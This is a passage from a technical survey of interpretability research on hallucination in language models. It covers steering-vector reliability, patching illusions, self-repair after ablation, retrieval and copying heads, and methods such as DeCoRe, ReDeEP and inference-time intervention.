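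Reversing the intervention is an easy additional check, because general damage usually makes a model worse in both directions. Luo and colleagues' vector had an effect of −3.90 when reversed, so it passed this check. An average can still hide inconsistent effects on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

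Researchers also need to check fluency and performance on unrelated tasks, and to read the changed answers. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which would also count as a refusal an answer that opens with an apology and then invents a birthday. Automatic judges can also be unreliable. Luo and colleagues' judge agreed too poorly with human raters to be usable (a macro-F1 of 0.562, where 1 is perfect). The human ratings supported an improvement in factual correction for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not for Qwen.

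### Activations that never occur in ordinary use

An intervention can pass these controls and still produce its effect in a way that plays no part in the model's ordinary mistakes. This can happen when it pushes activations outside their normal range. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping one name for another and adding random noise to the name's vector. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence normally give it 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they attended to the new right name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention abnormally, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. In the fact-recall experiments, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swaps did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists, though they do not conclude that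 the peak is false.

Patching a single direction can cause a subtler problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, researchers change only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

a(B) → a(B) + (v·a(A) − v·a(B))·v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is "dormant" because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third transmits the input. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values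 from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although the third unit still has the value 1. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in one MLP block so that patching it would reverse the model's preference between two names. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. Patching the whole block increased the difference by 8%. A direction trained in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the difference by 140.7%, and still reduced it by 127.5% without its roughly disconnected part. Patching the entire stream reduced it by 123.6%.

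Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that the third unit of the small network, which supposedly transmits the input, fails the same test. Without its disconnected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. Wu and colleagues think such directions show how a network distributes information over many units.

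The original paper anticipates part of this. It acknowledges that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of axes, and argues that a shift of almost half the logit difference matters because three such components could together change the answer. The dispute can't be settled with the small network, since patching the third unit alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The comparison with the whole block is more informative, because copying the whole block should have moved the output in the intended direction if the block normally carried the information.

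Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this approximation, the rest of the MLP block in GPT-2 had an effect of about −55%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most such excesses disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Much of the effect of a direction trained to suppress hallucination may likewise come from the training. Copying the whole activation from a run without the error requires no training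 and gives a baseline for how much that part of the model normally contributes.

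## Why removing a real cause can appear to do nothing

Ablation can make a real cause look irrelevant. When researchers remove a component, every later layer processes a changed residual stream, and the later outputs may change in a way that makes up for some or all of the loss. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to that logit:

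self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and ablation reduces that effect to about zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a researcher who looked only at the logit would underestimate the head's direct effect by 60%. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the restored amount is negative, because later parts of the model that relied on the head now work less well.

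This definition covers only what a component adds directly to the logit. A feature that marks a name as unfamiliar may influence the answer mainly through later heads and neurons. Other components can also compensate when such a feature is removed, but there is no simple baseline like the 0.5 to compare the result with.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair in GPT-2 Small while studying two-name sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads backup name movers. They suspected that dropout caused the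 self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to work even when parts are missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so the behaviour does not require dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred token, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered this logit also lowered it less. These changes were largest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

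Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. The text came from The Pile, Pythia's training data. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the Llama models. They replaced each head's output with the same head's output on unrelated text, and looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

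Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually partial when averaged over tokens but varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but they did not clearly correlate with the logit changes after its removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

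### How LayerNorm hides a loss

Self-repair occurred even after removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, so no other head or neuron comes after these heads, and only the final LayerNorm can compensate for their removal.

Let r be the final residual stream, S the factor by which LayerNorm divides it, and u the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for LayerNorm's other steps. The logit is then u·r / S. Removing a head changes the stream by Δr and the factor to S′:

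logit′ = u·(r + Δr) / S′ = (S/S′) × (u·r/S + u·Δr/S)

Inside the brackets, u·r/S is the original logit and u·Δr/S is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51 from the logit, and the rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30. No other head or neuron has changed its output, but the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because LayerNorm divides the stream by a slightly smaller number.

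The ratio tends to be above 1 because a head that supports the correct token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

Zero ablation can shorten the stream enough to raise the correct logit. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it shortened the stream by around 5%, a ratio of about 1.05. In the example, the rescaling would then add 0.75 and removing the head would subtract 0.53, so the logit would rise by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases even on tokens where the head had a positive direct effect. A researcher who saw only the increase would conclude that the head had lowered the correct logit. Zero ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance,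 which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) prefers mean ablation.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm, but their calculation divides the LayerNorm repair by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw values were too extreme to average. They treat the result as a sign that this mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

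The final LayerNorm changes the difference between two logits much less than it changes a single logit, because it rescales both by the same factor. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.04 to a margin of 2 between answering and abstaining. It also cannot change the sign of the margin, so if removing a feature should make a model write "I don't know" and the model still invents a date, the final LayerNorm is not the reason. It can still change the model's confidence, and entropy neurons, one type of confidence neuron, act through it.

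### Components that push back

Another kind of self-repair comes from components that counteract earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons.

A few neurons can do much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, they found that on more than 40% of the tokens examined, one of the layer's 11,008 neurons alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten that compensated most on at most 16% of the tokens, so removing a fixed set of neurons would not stop the repair.

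Attention heads can also counteract earlier components. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier components are about to repeat it. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the two-name sentences, the head suppresses the correct name. When the name movers are missing, this head and a similar one suppress that name less, and the two account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. Backup name movers, by contrast, attend more to a name once the name movers are no longer copying it.

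Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair as a whole is the release of an opposition that was already active. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activation in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, and vice versa. The contribution of a later component to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

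contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two values, and −1 at the value from the opposite statement. If a is −0.2 and γ is −0.3, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and −0.2 at the halfway point. Someone running an ablation study would count this difference of 0.3 as repair, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. This is good evidence, at least for this task, that the components do not switch on only after a failure. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs raise or lower the logits of words for truth and falsity, so the result may not hold for other components. In the two-name task, seven of the ten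 heads they could test followed the rule.

They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher figure, because deleting an activation shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its value on the opposite statement may not.

Models can also counteract steering. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head back into the stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell, and adding more of the output reduced it further. A steering vector may therefore have little effect even when the model uses the feature it represents, because later components counteract that feature's influence.

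### Self-repair and redundancy

An answer can also stay the same after an ablation because the model already had more than one copy of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this redundancy with two circuits joined by a logical OR. Either circuit is enough, so removing one doesn't change the answer. The other circuit works as it did before, whereas in self-repair the remaining components change their output.

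Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring the contributions of the remaining components before and after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the two-name task. Removing the three name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Also holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backup heads were therefore compensating for the loss, although they already contributed somewhat before the ablation.

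Redundancy and self-repair both make a joint ablation more damaging than the sum of separate ones. Removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a larger contrast in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The same could happen with hallucination-associated neurons if several of them carry the same signal.

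It is hard to know which components to remove together. Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main component is in place, a completely idle backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main component first, ablate each remaining head in turn, and rank the heads by how much larger their effects are than in the intact model. A known backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The ranking was less informative across 12 tests on several mechanisms, where its rank correlation with directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

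### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured three sources of self-repair in the two-name task. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the names. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

They then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, removing enough heads from each to take away a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, so its preference for the correct name became slightly stronger. The largest restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest has more suppression to release.

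If this holds generally, a null ablation is more reliable in a large model than in a small one. But size is not the only factor. McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers when recalling facts, while Pythia-6.9B restored only about a third in the two-name task. A low total can also hide a lot of compensation. One ablation caused a loss of 0.58 logits in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the loss rose to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads at their original outputs.

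### What a null result shows

If ablating a neuron has no effect on hallucination while the rest of the model is free to change, deleting that neuron alone does not help on the inputs tested. The neuron may still contribute to errors in the intact model, because a backup component can take over when it is removed. This result alone does not distinguish a mediator with a backup from a feature that merely shares a cause with the error.

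A null result is still some evidence against a large contribution. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so removing the most important ones usually still has a detectable effect. If the model restored 70% of a 1-logit contribution, a test with enough questions should detect the remaining loss of 0.3 logits. But the smallest Pythia model restored more than it had lost, so researchers cannot assume an upper limit on repair.

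Further tests can narrow down the explanation:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a group of components | redundant copies and backups | copies outside the group |
| Holding later components at their original outputs | repair by those components | redundancy; repair by other components |
| Holding the LayerNorm factor fixed | repair by normalisation | repair by heads and neurons |
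| Measuring the direct effect | what the component adds to the logit in the intact model | influence through later layers |
| Optimal ablation | damage from a misleading replacement value | redundancy and self-repair |

A group ablation needs a random group of the same size as a control, because removing more components usually does more damage. Holding later components fixed combines outputs that may never otherwise occur together. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.89 logits and held both the backup and the suppressing heads fixed. The loss was 1.77 logits, about twice the removed heads' direct contribution. Such a test can show that the fixed components were compensating, but the loss is not the "true" effect of the ablated component.

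Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that disrupts the model least. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) finds such a constant by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that doesn't depend on the input can have a smaller average effect. The method therefore helps avoid overstating a component's importance, but it doesn't stop later components from compensating for the removal.

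Optimal ablation also has a drawback for research on hallucination, because it chooses the constant that best preserves the model's predictions, including false ones. So if a feature has the same value on every test question, optimal ablation changes nothing, just like mean ablation over the obscure questions alone.

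## Retrieval and copying heads, whose removal produces contextual hallucination

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified a group of attention heads that they named retrieval heads. Self-repair can hide the effect of removing a component, but the effect of removing these heads is easy to see. A model that had been quoting a document correctly begins to leave parts out or invent an answer.

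### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test to find the heads. In this test, a model is asked a question whose answer appears only in a short sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. One of their needles was a tip about San Francisco, which recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park above any other activity. They checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

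A head "copies" a token if its largest attention weight falls on a position inside the needle that holds the same token the model is writing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies:

retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head / all needle tokens

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats all six. If a head attends most to the matching word while the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", but not the other three, its score is 3/6, or 0.5.

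Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, about 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, while 45 to 73% scored zero. Chat models and other variants had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models, so the heads seem to develop during pretraining.

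A high score doesn't prove that a head contributes to the answer, because the score depends on where the head attends, not on what it writes to the residual stream. The score also counts only tokens that the model outputs, so every head scores low when the model fails to repeat the needle, whatever the reason.

### What masking does

Masking a head usually means setting its output to zero (zero ablation). When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle-test score fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect.

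The failures came in a regular order, starting with incomplete answers once the heads with scores above about 0.4 were masked. For example, the model might mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues explain this order by differences between the heads. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every text tested, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens or texts. The weaker heads can thus compensate for some of the masked ones. The experiment does not show whether this is self-repair or redundancy.

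More realistic tasks gave similar results. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, which Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have learned about in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On general-knowledge and maths questions that the model had to answer immediately, masking either kind of head had little effect. When the model reasoned in writing first, masking retrieval heads greatly reduced performance because the model lost track of information in the question.

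*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One test, NQ-Swap, supplies a document in which a false answer replaces the true one, and the model should give the document's answer. Another, TriviaQA, asks trivia questions, here without a document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for the random heads is an average over several selections.

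| Heads masked | NQ-Swap, answer in document | TriviaQA, answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 56.6 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 42.9 | 55.8 |
| 10 random heads | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| 100 random heads | 54.7 | 47.0 |

Ten retrieval heads account for most of the loss on NQ-Swap. In the last two rows, masking 100 retrieval heads did more damage than masking 100 random heads when the answer was in the document, but less when the model had to answer from memory. This reversal is even better evidence of specificity, because general damage to the model would not produce it.

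The contrast is weaker for tasks that involve more than copying. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of masking 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

In this comparison, removing the retrieval heads lowered average accuracy on maths problems in several languages from 60.7% to 13.1%, but removing 50 random heads also lowered it, to 42.0%. On questions about a supplied passage, removing the retrieval heads lowered F1 from 31.7 to 23.5, while removing the random heads lowered it only to 30.2.

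Retrieval heads also matter in models that process both images and text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking the top 5% (58 heads) in Qwen3-VL-8B caused severe failures in finding both text and images. Masking 10% often made the model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, which suggests more general damage. Blocking only the attention paths from the evidence to the question and the answer also caused a large drop in performance.

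### Whether inactive heads cause ordinary errors

Masking shows that a model needs these heads to copy from a document, but it doesn't show that ordinary contextual hallucinations occur because the heads fail.

Wu and colleagues therefore also looked at errors the model made without masking. In some, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied irrelevant material. When the model invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, where attention often goes when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is faithful or hallucinated, but they do not report how many such errors they examined.

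Wu and colleagues' observation has at least two possible causal explanations. The retrieval heads may fail to find the needle, so the model guesses. Or the model may produce a guess first, such as going to the beach, which leaves the heads with no matching word to copy, so their inactivity is a result of the error. One could test between these by patching the heads' outputs from a run in which the model finds the needle into one in which it fails, and checking whether the model then answers correctly. Wu and colleagues did not run this test.

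Evidence from shorter documents makes inactive heads a less likely explanation. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined hallucinations that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced when answering from retrieved documents. For each one, they found the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words, and asked GPT-4o whether this passage revealed the conflict with the document. It did in 77.5% of cases, so in most of these errors the model seems to have attended to the right passage but failed to use it. Sun and colleagues suggest that heads which suppress copying, like the one McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, may be responsible, but they did not test this.

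The 77.5% figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement and describes attention in general, not just the retrieval heads. A head can also attend to a relevant passage without extracting the relevant detail. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most contextual hallucinations resemble the needle-test failures, in which attention rests on the first token.

Inactive retrieval heads may also explain ordinary hallucinations because masking these heads produces similar kinds of error. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) masked up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2 models that wrote paragraph-length answers from documents. Faithfulness fell as they masked more heads, whereas masking other heads at random had no significant effect. They sorted the errors by hand and found a mix similar to that of the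 unmodified model, with incomplete answers the most common type and fabricated content next. The masked model is therefore a good source of realistic errors, but the similarity doesn't show that inactive heads cause the unmodified model's errors. A model that attends to the right passage and then loses the information would also give incomplete or invented answers.

### Contrasting a model with its masked copy

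Gema and colleagues used masking to improve answers. Their method, DeCoRe, runs the model twice at each step, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and favours tokens that the intact model finds more likely than the masked one does:

log p(token) = (1 + α) · log p_base(token) − α · log p_masked(token) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the main version, α is the entropy of the intact model's next-token distribution, so the correction is strongest when that model is least certain.

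Suppose the intact model gives the document's answer a probability of 0.45 and a remembered answer 0.55, while the masked model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. With natural logarithms, α is 0.69. The formula raises the probability of the document's answer to 0.65, making it the more likely of the two.

The same formula equals log p_base plus α times the difference between log p_base and log p_masked. That difference is the total effect of the retrieval heads on the token's log-probability, so DeCoRe amplifies an effect the heads already have. It does not make them attend to anything they missed. If the heads were completely inactive, masking them would change nothing, and DeCoRe would not change the output.

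On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 60.6% to 66.1%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 76.1% to 79.8%. On ordinary questions with a supporting document, the smaller model improved only from 69.7% to 70.7%. A measure of factual consistency in news summaries rose from 47.6 to 66.1. Results on questions without a document hardly changed, with TriviaQA accuracy going from 56.6% to 56.4%. One would expect this pattern if the heads help the model use a document but do little to help it recall facts.

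DeCoRe's gains are weaker evidence about what causes the errors. Context-aware decoding, an older method, subtracts the predictions the same model makes without the document and uses no information about attention heads. It reached 74.2% on NQ-Swap with the smaller model, well above DeCoRe. Any method that favours the document over memory should help on NQ-Swap, where the two always conflict, even if the heads were working normally.

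Results on another benchmark, MemoTrap, show why a gain in faithfulness score should be compared with a random control. MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with completing a memorised phrase. DeCoRe raised accuracy from 65.9% to 74.1%, but masking 100 random heads raised it to 74.7% on average. In another test, the random masking cut the share of prompts on which the model followed all instructions from 70.2% to 48.9%. A damaged model may complete fewer memorised phrases because it recalls them less well, without being more faithful in general.

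Huang and colleagues generated unfaithful answers by masking 100 retrieval heads, then trained Llama-2 on both faithful and unfaithful answers, each marked with its type. At test time, they asked the model for the faithful type and subtracted its predictions for the unfaithful type. A separate model checked whether the documents supported each statement. The average share of supported statements was 73.0% after training on faithful answers alone, 80.0% after training on both types, and 82.4% with the subtraction. GPT-4o scored 82.3%.

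The improvement came with worse results on some tests. On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the answers covered 42.1% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 47.9% after training on faithful answers alone. Part of the gain in faithfulness may therefore come from saying less.

Huang and colleagues found that training with errors from masked retrieval heads improved faithfulness more than training with errors made by swapping names, corrupting relations or prompting for mistakes. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) adds a control for the choice of heads. It describes training models to prefer their normal answers over those of a copy with some heads masked. Masking retrieval heads gave better overall results on long inputs than masking the same number of random or non-retrieval heads. The choice of heads therefore matters, but better performance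 after training doesn't show what caused the earlier errors.

### Copying heads and stored knowledge

A contextual hallucination could also arise because knowledge in the model's weights overrides the document. Sun and colleagues built ReDeEP, a detector that measures the influence of both. They assume that attention heads bring in information from the document and that MLP blocks add knowledge from the weights.

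For each head, the external context score takes the 10% of document tokens with the most attention, averages their final-layer vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the token being generated. A high score means that the new token resembles what the head attended to. For each MLP block, the parametric knowledge score applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before and after the block, and measures how much the resulting next-token probabilities differ. ReDeEP adds up the knowledge scores of selected late MLP blocks and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with weights fitted to labelled answers:

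hallucination score = α · (sum of knowledge scores) − β · (sum of context scores)

The heads whose context scores were most related to hallucination tended to be copying heads. Sun and colleagues identified copying heads from the model's weights, as heads that raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, so this group may not match the retrieval heads exactly.

The better of two versions of ReDeEP detected hallucinations in human-annotated answers from retrieved documents with an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing method for Llama-2-7B, which uses a language model to check the answer against the source, scored 0.729. However, the context score was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads, far more than specialise in copying. This is probably because an unsupported answer resembles the document less, which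 lowers the score for almost any head. The score may therefore partly reflect an error already made rather than its cause.

Sun and colleagues tested the copying heads and late MLP blocks separately from the detector. In one test they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and in another they multiplied the output of five late MLP blocks by ten. The controls were nearby heads in the same layers and MLP blocks in adjacent layers. In both tests, existing truthful answers were less likely after the intervention on the selected components than after the intervention on the controls.

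These components therefore affect whether the model assigns a high probability to a faithful answer. The test provides less evidence about natural errors, because it started from truthful answers and did not count new hallucinations. A tenfold increase also pushes the MLP output far outside its usual range.

Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by amplifying the copying heads and weakening the late MLP blocks whenever the hallucination score passed a threshold. In GPT-4o's comparisons for truthfulness, the resulting answers did moderately better than the unmodified model's. Because the experiment changed both groups at once, it does not show which of them helped.

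*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scores to questions about financial reports. It computed them in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and trained a classifier to flag unsupported sentences. On Qwen's own answers, the classifier reached an F1 of 74.7%, a measure that combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. ReDeEP had found a correlation between copying heads and context scores in Llama, but *InterpDetect* did not find it in Qwen, so it used scores from all heads.

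The same classifier reached an F1 of 75.4% on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen did not write these answers, so its activations cannot have caused their errors. This makes the classifier useful for monitoring a model whose internals are inaccessible, but it also means that the scores can detect a mismatch between answer and document without measuring how the mistake arose. Tan and colleagues left interventions on Qwen's components to future work.

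### Copying words and copying meanings

The retrieval score counts only exact matches, but a faithful answer may paraphrase or translate its source. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found separate heads for copying tokens and for copying concepts (here, whole words or names that span several tokens).

Feucht and colleagues identified both kinds of head with activation patching. A prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeats the random tokens and the "w". They took a head's output just before the second "w" and copied it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head had probably carried the whole word. For token copying, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability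 of the next token. Both scores measure a causal effect, unlike the retrieval score.

The two rankings had little overlap. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept-copying heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms, but not verbatim copying. Ablating the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 of these heads ablated, the model changed the words when asked to repeat a sentence but kept most of the meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since each group of heads could do this alone. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

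A model that loses its token-copying heads may therefore fail a test of exact wording and still be faithful to the document. A search for heads based on exact matches may also miss those that matter for summaries and translations. *DySCO* (2026) instead selects heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant context in realistic tasks, whether or not the model repeats the same words.

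Using text from the context can also cause errors when that text is misleading. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly sentences in the context influence a model's answer. Masking 2 to 4% of the attention heads reduced this influence from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while masking the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Masking the selected heads also raised accuracy in five of six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, when the context was present, but lowered it by 2.3 points on average when there was no context.

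## Attention heads selected because they predict truthfulness

Researchers identify retrieval heads by where they attend, but select truthfulness heads by how well a probe can predict truthfulness from a head's output, regardless of how that output affects the answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITI, the best-known method for finding and steering truthfulness heads.

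### How ITI works

ITI needs questions with both true and false answers. Li and colleagues took them from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They ran each question and answer through LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded every head's output at the last token of the answer and trained a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones.
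2. They ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out questions and kept the best 48.
3. For each of these heads, they computed a truthful direction θ, which runs from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones and has length 1. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
4. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of each chosen head at every token:

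a(x) → a(x) + α·σ·θ

With α set to 15, ITI shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations along θ. If the standard deviation is 0.2, ITI adds 3. This shift probably takes the head well outside its ordinary range, although ITI changes fewer than 5% of the heads.

### The gains on TruthfulQA and their cost

TruthfulQA scores written answers for both truth and informativeness, because an answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful but is uninformative. ITI raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers rated truthful from 31.6% to 49.1%. The combined score, which multiplies the truth and informativeness scores, rose less, from 30.5% to 43.5%. This implies that informativeness fell from about 97% to 89%. Raising α further made answers more truthful but eventually lowered the combined score. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI doubled the combined score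 from 32.5% to 65.1%.

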